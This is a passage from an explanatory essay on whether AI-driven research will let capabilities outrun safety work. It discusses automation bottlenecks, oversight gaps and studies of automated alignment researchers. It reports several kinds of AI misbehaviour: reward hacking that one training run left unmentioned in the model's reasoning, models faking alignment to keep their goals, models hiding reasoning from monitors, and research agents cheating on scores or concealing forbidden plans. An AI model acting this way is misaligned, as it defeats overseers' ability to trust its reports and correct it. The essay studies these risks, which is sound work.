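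Hardly anyone has studied how large this effect is. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same amount of time to solve the same problem, such as speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small open-source language model. If 1,000 agents achieve little more than 100 do, the limit is somewhere in between. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how easily a company can raise that limit.

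### Data and automatic checking

AI companies are running short of new internet text to train models on, and people may not be able to write useful demonstrations for a system that is better than they are. In mathematics and programming, companies have largely worked around both problems by training models on problems whose answers a computer can check. If a check takes ten minutes, one machine can do more than 50,000 a year. Checking a drug designed by a model takes much longer, because the most important test is a trial in people that may take several years.

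Slow feedback is mostly not a problem for AI research, because AI agents can test many changes quickly, though some choices take months to pay off. Some software progress also reduces the need for data, because better methods learn more from the same text. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress has been of this kind, which would make data less of a bottleneck.

A shortage of data could do more to limit what an intelligence explosion produces than to prevent one. Ord points out that even unlimited effective compute might not make current systems good at work when nobody has a clear way to rate the results. Such work might include judging whether a safety argument is sound.

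At the workshop behind Toner and colleagues' report, experts disagreed about whether an AI able to do AI research would be good at most other things. Some thought it obvious that it would, while others expected each new field to need expensive data of its own. The answer depends partly on how much a system can learn from a few examples, and on whether simulations and automated laboratories can replace slow trial and error in the real world. If they can't, AI companies will be automated some time before AI has large effects elsewhere, and governments could use that time to respond.

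In the economist Benjamin Jones's model of research, the speed-up in a field depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are, so the same AI system could transform software design and do much less for cancer treatment. Fields that depend on slow feedback or human judgement would lag, and some kinds of safety research depend on both.

### Explosion, levelling off or ordinary tools

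Experts disagree widely about how much these limits matter. In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the automation of AI research with people from frontier AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Toner and colleagues report that those with strong views mostly fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to systems far more capable than people, and the other expected slower progress that levels off much earlier. Some observers expect only an extension of existing software tools, like the move from paper to spreadsheets.

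Much of the disagreement came from different pictures of how automation works, which made it easy for participants to talk past one another. Toner and colleagues describe four of these pictures. Each predicts something different about the pace of progress and how staff spend their time:

| Picture | What happens | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI makes research 1.2 times as fast, then 10, 100 and 1,000 times | The pace keeps rising from one model to the next, although chips and staff grow no faster than before |
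| Fizzle | AI does more of the work, but improvements become too hard to find | AI's share of the work rises while the pace stalls or falls |
| Amdahl's law | AI never learns to do certain tasks | The pace levels off, and staff spend nearly all their time on the same few tasks |
| Expanding pie | Progress keeps requiring new kinds of human work | Staff keep moving to tasks that hardly existed a year earlier |

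The view of AI as an ordinary tool fits best with the last two pictures because people remain central in both. Progress could still be very fast with an expanding pie.

Anthropic's apparent doubling in pace came after the workshop. It counts against the idea that AI helps no more than a slightly better programming language would, but it is consistent with all four pictures. A second doubling would be more informative, particularly if research compute had not grown unusually fast between the two. A company could also record what its researchers do each week to see whether the tasks left to people are disappearing, staying the same or being replaced by new ones.

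Even then, people on both sides could explain away the results. Their predictions would be easier to test if they named the bottleneck and a date in advance. For example, "AI will not be choosing research directions at any frontier company by the end of 2028" is easier to check than "AI will always need people for something," which would be hard to disprove for a very long time.

AI companies could test now how much a shortage of chips would slow progress. A company could give some research teams ten times as many AI agents with the usual compute, give others ten times the compute with the usual number of agents, and compare what they discover in three months. If the extra agents achieved almost nothing without more compute, compute would be the main limit on research at that company. If they achieved nearly as much as the extra compute, a shortage of chips would be a much weaker reason to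 expect progress to slow.

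## Why would safety research fall behind?

A shortage of chips or staff would slow capabilities research and safety research alike, so safety research falls behind only if something slows it more. People who expect this to happen cite the difficulty of measuring safety, safety work that must wait for future systems or can only move at human speed, the way companies divide their resources, and the loss of human understanding as AI does more of the building.

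### Safety is harder to measure

An AI agent that can time training code can try a thousand changes overnight and keep the ones that make the code faster. Safety research often lacks such a simple measure of progress. Researchers usually need to know how a model would behave when nobody is checking, but a test only records how it behaves under observation. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities for this reason. If models try to hide their misbehaviour, researchers can't easily tell whether safety is improving.

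Google ran into this problem by accident. Language models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers read it to catch reward hacking, which means getting a good grade through a shortcut that the designers didn't intend. A model might, for example, rewrite a test so that it always passes. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for such shortcuts mistakenly applied to the written reasoning too. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

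| What Google measured | Change over the training run |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the model's reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the model's solutions that tend to go with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Counting only the words would have made the penalty look like a great success. If the second line reflects the true number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably made the model mention its hacks less often, though it may not have caused the rise in hacking. This was one small run that wasn't used for any production model, but Google gives it as an example of why it doesn't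 penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Some parts of safety research have good measures. For example, researchers can plant faults in a program and count how many a monitoring system catches. Google noticed the silent hacking because it had a second measure that didn't depend on the model's own words. Capability scores can also mislead, as they did when agents in *PostTrainBench* trained on the test questions. But a company soon finds out if a supposedly faster kernel is slow, because it uses the kernel every day. By contrast, a hidden fault in a model's goals might have no visible effect until the model is in a position to do harm. AI may well speed up the measurable parts of safety research as much as it speeds up capabilities research, in which case only the rest would fall behind.

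Even setting a target for safety research can be hard. Cheng noted in November 2026 that Anthropic's public Frontier Safety Roadmap, which covers some of the company's highest-priority goals, had no goal for alignment. Anthropic does a lot of alignment research, so the omission may only mean that alignment goals outsiders could check are difficult to write.

### Work that has to wait for the system

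Researchers can't properly study some safety problems until systems with those problems exist. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, discusses two such problems in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025).

One difficulty is supervising a system that is smarter than its supervisors. People can still read through what today's models do and judge it directly, which gives them a correct answer to test their methods against. Once a model's work becomes too subtle for them to judge, they no longer have that answer. Hubinger thinks developers haven't really met this problem yet. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode".

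Hubinger's other problem is training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business for profit. His argument has four steps:

1. Companies have good commercial reasons to train models on such tasks, and money and influence help with nearly all of them.
2. Enough training of this kind produces a model that consistently pursues long-term goals.
3. Most models like that would pretend to share their developers' goals during training, in order to keep their own.
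4. The training rewards only results, so once a model is pretending, nothing in it pushes the model's real goals back towards what people want.

In early 2024, Hubinger put the chance that this would become a catastrophic problem at 20% to 25%. In late 2025, he still considered it the most worrying possibility. Developers had learned little about it because they had done little training on tasks like these. In an intelligence explosion, they might have only weeks to study the first model with this problem before a more capable one replaced it.

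Researchers can avoid some of the wait by deliberately training a model to have a particular fault, then testing whether their methods can find or fix it. They call such a model a "model organism", by analogy with the fruit flies that biologists study. Since they know the fault is there, they can score the methods. Hubinger thinks researchers can probably begin to study training on long tasks this way before it becomes a problem in practice. This helps, but a deliberate fault may be easier to find than one that arose by itself, and nobody can measure how much easier until the real fault appears.

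Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left an AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work, thinks waiting does little harm. In the online discussion of Hubinger's essay, he compares alignment to bridge building, where engineers learn from each collapse. He argues that developers can fail many times and recover, because no new model will suddenly become powerful enough to take over. He says new models need a lot of capital and improve fairly slowly during training, and that progress from one model to the next has been smooth.

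Hubinger answered that progress is smooth but exponential, so the step from each model to the next keeps getting bigger. Another participant asked what units he was using, since exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If people instead compare each model's answers with its predecessor's, the newer model's advantage doesn't seem to be growing.

The size of the improvement from one model to the next may matter less than this exchange suggests. Even if each improvement were small, an intelligence explosion could leave too little time to learn from each failure. Agar's similar argument has the same problem.

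### Human judgement and work in sequence

Some safety work consists of deciding what people want. A company that trains a model to be both honest and helpful has to decide what the model should do when the two conflict. Somebody also has to decide how safe the model must be. According to Transformer, the AI professor Stuart Russell has said that companies need to make their systems "millions of times safer" to bring the risk down to what people accept from nuclear reactors. Other people would set a different standard. AI can inform this decision, but there are obvious reasons not to leave it to the system whose safety is in question.

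Some safety work has to happen in order or over a set period. Developers find a fault, work out what caused it, change the training, retrain the model and check that the fault hasn't come back in a subtler form. A study of how people's reliance on a model changes over six months takes six months. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to speed up fields that advance through reasoning or simulation much more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments. Safety research includes both kinds of work.

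Capabilities research also requires judgement calls and steps that must be done in order, including training runs that take months. These bottlenecks would therefore make safety research fall behind only if it has more of them. By Amdahl's law, if people had to do 5% of capabilities research and 20% of safety research, even infinitely fast AI could speed up capabilities research at most 20-fold and safety research at most fivefold.

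Those shares are made up, and nobody has measured the real ones. Hubinger expects the hardest parts of alignment research to need substantial human involvement. But much of the work he recommends, such as examining the computations inside a model, takes a lot of ordinary coding and experimenting, which AI already speeds up. Safety research could plausibly lag for this reason, but the argument rests mostly on intuition about how safety researchers spend their time.

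### Two speeds and a fixed year

These differences could leave a dangerous capability without safeguards for months. In a hypothetical case, the capability and the safeguards against it would each take three years of research at today's pace. If AI makes capabilities research ten times as fast and safety research three times as fast, the capability arrives in a little under four months and the safeguards arrive after a year. In the roughly eight months between, capabilities advance as far as they would in seven years at today's pace.

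If AI sped up both capabilities research and safety research tenfold, their results would again arrive at the same time. But people would have less than four months, instead of three years, for work that AI doesn't speed up, such as recruiting inspectors or passing a law.

Now add one year of safety work that nothing can speed up, perhaps a year-long trial of the finished safeguards:

| Speed-up of capabilities research | Speed-up of safety research | Fixed safety work | Danger arrives | Safeguards arrive | Capability progress in between, in years at today's pace |
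|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 3 years | 3 years | 0 |
| 10 times | 3 times | None | 0.3 years | 1 year | 7 |
| 10 times | 10 times | None | 0.3 years | 0.3 years | 0 |
| None | None | 1 year | 3 years | 4 years | 1 |
| 10 times | 3 times | 1 year | 0.3 years | 2 years | 17 |
| 10 times | 10 times | 1 year | 0.3 years | 1.3 years | 10 |

Because of the fixed year, the safeguards arrive a year after the danger even if AI speeds up the rest of safety research as much as capabilities research. They would also be a year late without AI help, but capabilities would advance by only one year's worth of progress during that delay, compared with ten years' worth under the tenfold speed-ups. If AI could do the other three years of safety work instantly, the safeguards would still arrive about eight months after the danger. Starting the fixed year early would help much more, but people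 can do that only if the work doesn't depend on a system that nobody has built yet.

The example assumes that nobody slows down when the danger appears. It also assumes that safeguards are useless until complete, though unfinished ones would probably prevent some harm.

### Institutions keep their own pace

Much of the work that is hard to speed up happens outside laboratories. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to explain why. If history had run ten times as fast, the crisis would have lasted about 31 hours instead of 13 days. The lost time would have mattered because faster technology doesn't make people think or talk faster, and MacAskill and Moorhouse compare its effect to everyone being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that if the Americans had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they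 would have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

Political institutions have the same difficulty, because elections and budgets follow fixed schedules. Governments may also make bad decisions under time pressure, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues give the example of AI restrictions that are too broad or unenforceable. They add that rapid progress could instead push governments into useful reforms, and that AI could help officials by making better forecasts. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect AI advisers to help a good deal, though people would still have to understand the advice and agree to act on it.

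Britain, for example, is moving fairly quickly, but perhaps not quickly enough. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He wants the G20 countries to reach an agreement in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A year would be fast for an international agreement on a new technology, but Lifland and colleagues expect the first superhuman AI researcher in 2027 too.

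### Money, staff and chips

Safety research started with far fewer resources than capabilities research. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a 2023 essay, counted about 300 alignment researchers in the world and estimated that capabilities researchers outnumbered them roughly 300 to 1. OpenAI's team for aligning systems smarter than people had about seven members.

Those figures are much too old to describe the field now, and there seem to be no good public replacements. METR tried to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but the attempt ended before it reached a conclusion. The old ratio also exaggerates the imbalance in one respect, because it leaves out people who work on other kinds of safety, such as security or preventing misuse.

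How a company divides its compute between safety and capabilities research may soon matter more than how it divides its staff. AISI told Burnham that OpenAI had valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). A company with that much AI labour could multiply its safety effort within a day by reassigning agents, but it could also let safety shrink to a tiny share of its research without firing any safety researchers.

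Safety research would fall further behind if its share of resources shrank, but having a smaller share than capabilities research doesn't by itself have this effect. If capabilities research gets 95% of the resources and safety research gets 5%, and AI makes both ten times as productive, their relative pace stays the same. As the smaller field, safety research might even benefit more, since it probably has more easy problems left and fewer people duplicating one another's work.

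Safety research could easily fall behind when companies compete. Better capabilities bring in revenue, which pays for more chips, but a safeguard against a danger that hasn't appeared yet brings in very little. A company that reassigns chips to safety also risks losing its lead to one that doesn't. Unlike the other reasons, this is one that people could remove by deciding to. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that the basic methods of using AI to help people supervise stronger AI have worked better than he expected, but that researchers have put less effort into them than he hoped. He thinks the risk from misaligned AI depends heavily on how hard people try, and that political will for international coordination and large investments in safety could bring it down to 7%.

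### Losing sight of how AI systems are built

As AI systems take over the work of building AI, people may understand that work less and less. Chan, Padarath and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI development needs and how much it gets. They use "oversight" to mean understanding the process and using that understanding to control it, for instance by checking an agent's code for errors.

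Automation could widen the gap between how much work needs checking and how much people can check. Agents produce more work, and some of it may be harder to follow than human work, perhaps because it uses unfamiliar mathematics. If each new model is a bigger advance than the last, mistakes also become more serious. Meanwhile, the company may employ fewer people who can check the work, and those who remain lose the detailed knowledge that comes from building things themselves.

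If 20 engineers can each carefully review ten changes a day to a company's training software, they can review everything while they write about 200 changes a day themselves. If agents start producing 4,000 a day, the team can review one in twenty. After two years without writing any of the software, the engineers may also miss problems in the changes they do review, because the agents have replaced most of the system they remember.

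*Measuring AI R&D Automation* also lists ways automation could narrow the gap. Agents leave detailed records of what they do, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human staff would hardly tolerate. If agents take over routine coding, people have more time to check the results, and more capable agents may make fewer mistakes. The paper compares this to high-level programming languages. Most programmers no longer write a processor's basic instructions, yet they can now build more complicated software that still does roughly what they intended.

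That analogy is encouraging but incomplete. Compilers, which translate code into instructions for the processor, apply fixed rules and rarely contain serious errors. Research agents choose their own methods and sometimes cheat. Their records help only if they are accurate, and Google's training run shows how a developer can unintentionally make a model's written reasoning less informative. Companies could also spend the time that agents save on even more capabilities research. Whether people can still follow AI development will depend a good deal on how companies use that time.

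### Does useful AI have to be aligned?

The main argument against expecting a lag is that capabilities can't get very far ahead of alignment, because an AI system that doesn't do what people want isn't much use. On this view, companies will fix disobedience, cheating and other alignment problems as they improve their products, and if a company fails to fix them, its capabilities research will slow down too.

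Some recent evidence supports this. In 2019, prominent researchers were debating whether AI could ever understand human values. Language models then learned a great deal about those values, mostly as a by-product of learning to predict human writing. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, partly because current models are more aligned than he expected.

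Hubinger agrees that most current models are fairly well aligned. He has also become less worried that learning to predict text could by itself produce a dangerously misaligned model. By late 2025, he put the chance of a catastrophic problem from that source at 1% to 5%, down from 5% to 10%.

Commercial pressure on AI companies acts mostly on visible faults, because customers can only complain about faults they notice. A homeowner will object to a dripping tap the same day, but may live for years with dangerous wiring behind the wall. In an automated laboratory, an agent that falsified its results would cause obvious trouble, but one that did excellent research while pursuing goals of its own would look like a success.

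Hubinger thinks the faults developers have found so far were easy to find. Models that pretended to be aligned often wrote down their real reasons, and researchers could provoke bad behaviour with made-up scenarios. He expects more capable models to hide their faults better, and notes that models are already getting better at recognising tests.

Hubinger describes the remaining uncertainty with a scale from his colleague Chris Olah, on which alignment could be trivial, or as hard as inventing the steam engine, completing the Apollo programme, or solving the P versus NP problem in computer science. If companies only have to train away faults that they can easily detect, alignment is no harder than the steam engine, and he expects them to succeed. But he thinks it could well be as hard as Apollo, and that good behaviour in today's models is only weak evidence against this, because people can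 still check what those models do.

Nate Soares, another safety researcher, makes a stronger claim. He expects that at some point AI systems' abilities will rapidly extend to many new kinds of problem but their alignment won't, so safeguards that had worked will fail. He calls this the sharp left turn. The smooth progress of recent years is some evidence against it. Hubinger's concern doesn't require a sudden change, since steady improvement would also take models past the point where people can judge their work.

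The argument that AI must be aligned to be useful is a good reason to expect companies to keep up with fixing faults that annoy customers or spoil experiments. It is a much weaker reason to expect them to fix other faults, and an intelligence explosion would leave less time to find those before they cause harm.

### Is there already a gap?

Many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI seem to think safety research is falling behind. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios in November that many of them no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that researchers had found no technical solution for controlling the most advanced models, which had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some models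 hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

Worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so we can't tell from the article how widespread the fear is. But in the replies Mills quotes, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claimed that safety methods are keeping up. OpenAI said that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that the hardest safety work was still ahead and that it might slow down or hold back. Mills also quotes Anthropic's alignment lead, who wrote in September that AI development was quickly becoming "too fast for us to keep safe".

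The AI Security Institute has tested frontier models for three years. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) reported in October that progress had outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk and oversee their systems. The following month, the institute wrote in its letter to Burnham that there was "no reliable evidence" that current techniques could ensure the safety of more capable systems. Faisal also quotes the institute's statement that nobody knows how to make a model consistently act as its developers intend.

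All this is good evidence that the strongest models can do more than their developers can safely control, but weaker evidence that AI caused this gap by speeding up capabilities research more than safety research. Companies have also bought many more chips, and each increase in ability makes a model harder to control, so the gap could have opened even if AI had not sped up research. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research when it assessed Gemini 4 Argon in October, although AI had automated some parts of the work. Companies could test whether AI contributed to the gap by measuring whether it helps their safety teams as much as their other teams. Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend measuring this because there is very little data.

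Withholding a model from the public may do little to close the gap between capabilities and safety research. As Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The developer can still use the model to do AI research, and if the model is better at capabilities research than at safety research, the gap could keep growing.

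## Can AI speed up safety research too?

An AI system that can do capabilities research should also be able to do a good deal of safety research, since both involve writing code, training models and interpreting the results. If a company assigned enough of its automated researchers to safety, safety research might keep pace with capabilities even in an intelligence explosion. Experiments in 2026 suggest that automated research works for safety problems with a clear measure of success. Whether it works for other safety problems, where people would have to take more of the results on trust, is much less certain.

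### OpenAI's superalignment plan

The best-known version of this plan is OpenAI's "Superalignment" team, announced in July 2023 and led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, describes the plan as building a trustworthy AI that is about as good as a human at alignment research, then using it to solve the rest of the alignment problem. OpenAI gave the team four years and, as The Decoder reported, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

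Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never gave the team the compute it had promised. Leike and Sutskever left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the team's share would have shrunk as the company bought more compute, because the promise covered only a fifth of what it had in 2023. If OpenAI's compute tripled every year, that amount would have been less than 1% of the total after three years.

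The plan's collapse is weak evidence about whether AI can do alignment research, because OpenAI barely tried. The idea also continued after the team ended. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, the pseudonymous writer frmsaul (2026) calls it the AI companies' main alignment strategy.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, an essay from April 2025, explains why this route looks easier than having people solve the whole problem:

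1. An AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts is no harder to align than a superintelligence.
2. So if people could align a superintelligence by themselves, they could also align an automated researcher of this kind.
3. The automated researchers could then do the remaining work much faster than people could.

The plan might also succeed where people alone would fail, since people might be able to align an AI researcher but not a superintelligence. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes a scenario in which 10,000 copies of the most competent and trustworthy researchers run at ten times human speed. They would do 100,000 years of research every year, though the copies would duplicate some of it and have to wait for experiments. They might start by aligning a system slightly more capable than themselves, which could then align the next.

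Every step in that chain has to work. If each generation had a 95% chance of aligning its successor, ten generations in a row would succeed only about 60% of the time.

### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

A central problem in alignment research is how people can train AI systems smarter than themselves. In April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, tested automated alignment researchers on a small version of this problem. A weak model stood in for the people and taught a stronger one. Some of the weak model's answers were wrong, so the stronger model had to learn from them without copying the mistakes.

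The measure of success was how much of the gap between the two models a training method closed:

performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's best score − teacher's score)

The student's best score is its score after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60% and the student's best score is 80%, a student that reaches 65% with the teacher's help has recovered 0.25 of the gap.

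The main task was predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. They reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. One of their simpler methods, which scored 0.75, kept only the half of the training examples where the teacher's answer fitted the way the student already grouped similar examples.

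The comparison favoured the agents. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total, and they were adjusting old methods instead of looking for new ones. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts to the program that scored them, so some of the 0.97 may reflect luck. But luck can't explain most of it, because their best method also worked on tasks they hadn't practised on. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that this method recovered 0.94 of the gap in math and 0.47 in coding, where the human-tuned methods recovered about half as much. Another of the agents' methods recovered 0.75 in math but made the coding results worse.

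The methods may not carry over to frontier models, and a company can't make its products safer with methods that work only on small ones. When Wen and colleagues tried one on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's real training systems, the gain was half a point, which could easily have been chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it in the paper as one that had scored 0.78. They tried only one method and suspect that they adapted it badly, so the result doesn't rule out better ones.

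The agents also cheated. On math problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the student to choose it, ignoring the teacher. On coding problems, where the student was supposed to judge whether a program was correct, agents ran the program instead. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught, but had not predicted any of these tricks, even though they had chosen the task because it was easy to score.

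People still helped by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point. The agents then recovered about four times as much of the gap as the human-tuned methods did. When they weren't given starting points, they all settled on similar ideas and recovered a little under three times as much.

### Treating ten known faults

The second study came out in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, asked agents to fix ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, reward hacking, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to help with something harmful. For each fault, the process was:

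1. Four agents survey the existing research.
2. Five automated alignment researchers, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, each propose a training method and describe it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitor reads the code and rejects any method that uses test questions or imitates a stronger model.
4. Each agent trains the faulty model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scores it.
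5. The agents read one another's results and try again, for up to 48 hours.

Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and a method's score on each was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that it closed. The study combined these scores with a geometric mean, which falls further than an ordinary average when one score is low. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks averages 57%, but its geometric mean is 40%. An agent therefore gained little by fixing a fault in one kind of test and leaving it in another.

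| Test | Result of the agents' best methods |
|---|---|
| Closing the gap to perfect behaviour | 26% to 96%, depending on the fault |
| A benchmark the agents never saw | Better than the original model for all ten faults |
| Models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large | The improvement remained |
| Long conversations with an AI auditor that invents its own scenarios | Better for almost every fault and length of conversation |

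The agents also did better than experienced people. Chen and colleagues recruited 28 safety researchers, who had each written a paper on at least one of the faults, and gave them up to eight hours to devise a method. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents' labour was also cheaper. Five agents working for the full 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost $960, not counting the chips, while one researcher working for eight hours at $150 an hour cost $1,200.

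But the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each fault and kept the best. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both improved the model and passed a check for damage to its other abilities. An agent could revise a method that failed that check and try again. Chen and colleagues accept that the comparison isn't direct, and Anthropic reads it as support for a division of labour in which agents find promising methods and people refine them.

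More surprisingly, human ideas didn't help the agents. In 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea, they did about as well as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. People gave a different kind of help in the April study, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. In that study, they spread the agents across many approaches, whereas here they mostly gave each run one idea to begin with. The newer agents had also read a survey of the field before they started.

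The check for damage was weak because it would normally catch a drop in score only if the drop exceeded about 11 to 13 points. After training, all ten models scored lower on a test of following instructions, and for five of the faults the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. Any one of these drops could be noise, but it is unlikely that all ten were. Since following instructions is a large part of what people want from an aligned model, some of the methods may have reduced one alignment problem while causing another.

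Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most cases the agent just retrained the same model in case it scored higher by chance, but in a few it tried to hide a forbidden plan from the monitor. None of the 39 became a reported result. The true number could be higher, because the count includes only cheating that another AI system detected.

Another experiment is directly relevant to whether each AI system could align its successor. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, before it had received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data and raised the model's alignment score to 65%. The version Anthropic released scored 72% after its full alignment training. By comparison, the best agent in *PostTrainBench* reached less than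 half the average score of the developers' own models. The two experiments used different agents and tests, but their results don't suggest that alignment training is harder to automate than other training when agents have a score to improve.

The weakness is that Sonnet 5 was optimizing the same score that the researchers used to judge it. A model can learn to score well with a particular auditor without becoming safer elsewhere. Nobody tested whether the improvement would last through a lot of further training on other tasks.

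Slow tests could also hold back safety research. The agents were able to try 150 methods because each took half an hour to train. Chen and colleagues expect some harder faults to appear only after a model has worked on a task for days. If each test took three days, five agents working without pause would need three months to try 150 methods. Alignment would then improve more slowly than capabilities that can be tested faster, even with AI doing both kinds of research.

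### Three kinds of alignment work

In both studies, people decided what to measure. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, published by Forethought, treats that decision as a different kind of work from running the experiments, and expects AI to take it over at a different time. He distinguishes three kinds:

| Kind of work | Example | What automating it requires |
|---|---|---|
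| Empirical research | Finding out which training methods reduce deception | Mostly the same abilities as capabilities research, plus good measures to aim at |
| Conceptual research | Deciding what counts as deception and how to measure it | A way to recognise progress when no test can confirm it |
| Direct work | Checking a particular model's training data for examples that reward deception | Good judgement about alignment, and a safe way to give AI a part in the training |

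Cotton-Barratt sees little need for special efforts to automate empirical research. Companies are already building AI that can design and run experiments, and it should be able to run alignment experiments too. If he is right, this part of safety research will speed up at about the same time as capabilities research. People would then be more useful working on better metrics, because thousands of agents can waste a lot of effort on a bad one.

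Conceptual research needs more deliberate help. He suggests collecting good examples to train models on, building tools to get better theoretical work from them, and designing benchmarks for this kind of reasoning. He has some reservations, since an AI that is good at theory could also help people develop dangerous technologies, but he thinks accelerating conceptual research would probably be good overall.

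Direct work is engineering that aims to make one particular system safer. Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 is an example. Cotton-Barratt thinks this could eventually go much further, and that a model that cares about being aligned could reflect on its own behaviour and help to correct it. He compares this to meditation, as opposed to performing neurosurgery on oneself. The model would apply its full intelligence to the problem, but only if it started out with enough honesty and concern for alignment, and people would find it hard to be confident that it had.

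### Raising a number and using judgement

Carlsmith's essay explains why conceptual research may be so much harder to automate. He sorts research by how people judge it. In what he calls "number-go-up" work, people check whether a score improved. In normal science, they have to interpret experiments, but a wrong interpretation tends to lead to predictions that later experiments contradict. In conceptual research, they can only think about an argument and discuss it.

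If a researcher claims that a new training method halves the rate of deception, someone can measure the rate. Experiments on today's models can also test parts of the claim that deception in much smarter models would have the same cause as it does in today's. But a claim that a safety plan covers every important way a superintelligence could go wrong can't be tested this way before people have to rely on the plan. Carlsmith compares this sort of work to philosophy and forecasting the distant future, where intelligent people have long disagreed.

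Capabilities research involves a lot of "number-go-up" work, which aims to improve a measurable score. Safety research includes some of this work, as both Anthropic studies show, and a great deal of normal science. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating both kinds of work. Alignment researchers can run experiments at computer speed, examine everything inside a model, and often need less compute than capabilities researchers.

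He plans to automate this empirical work first and use it to find better ways of judging conceptual work. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test which kinds of AI assistance help those people notice. They could also test whether physicists who don't know string theory can use AI to reproduce a recent result in the field. If a technique helps people judge work beyond their expertise in tests like these, where the answers are known, there is more reason to trust it on questions nobody has answered.

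This seems the most promising way to extend automation beyond measurable problems, but it depends on how well the lessons carry over. Experts can at least check the mathematics in string theory. A technique that works there might fail on a disagreement about what an AI system "wants", where experts may not agree on which argument is good.

Carlsmith also finds some comfort in companies' strong incentive to solve the problem, since they want AI to do other work that is hard to judge, such as product design and business strategy. But they may not solve it in time, because a company in the middle of an intelligence explosion might automate AI research long before it turns to this other work. Mistakes are also more serious in safety research. A company can restart a training run that a bad idea has ruined, but it may not get another chance after relying on a flawed argument that a dangerous model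 is safe.

### When people cannot check the work

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research could lead people into that mistake even if the AI systems aren't trying to deceive anyone. They focus on the overall judgement a company has to make, before it uses a new model, about how likely the model is to be scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own).

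Nobody can test this directly, so researchers have to judge it from indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. People are often bad at such judgements, and later experiments may not expose an error in time.

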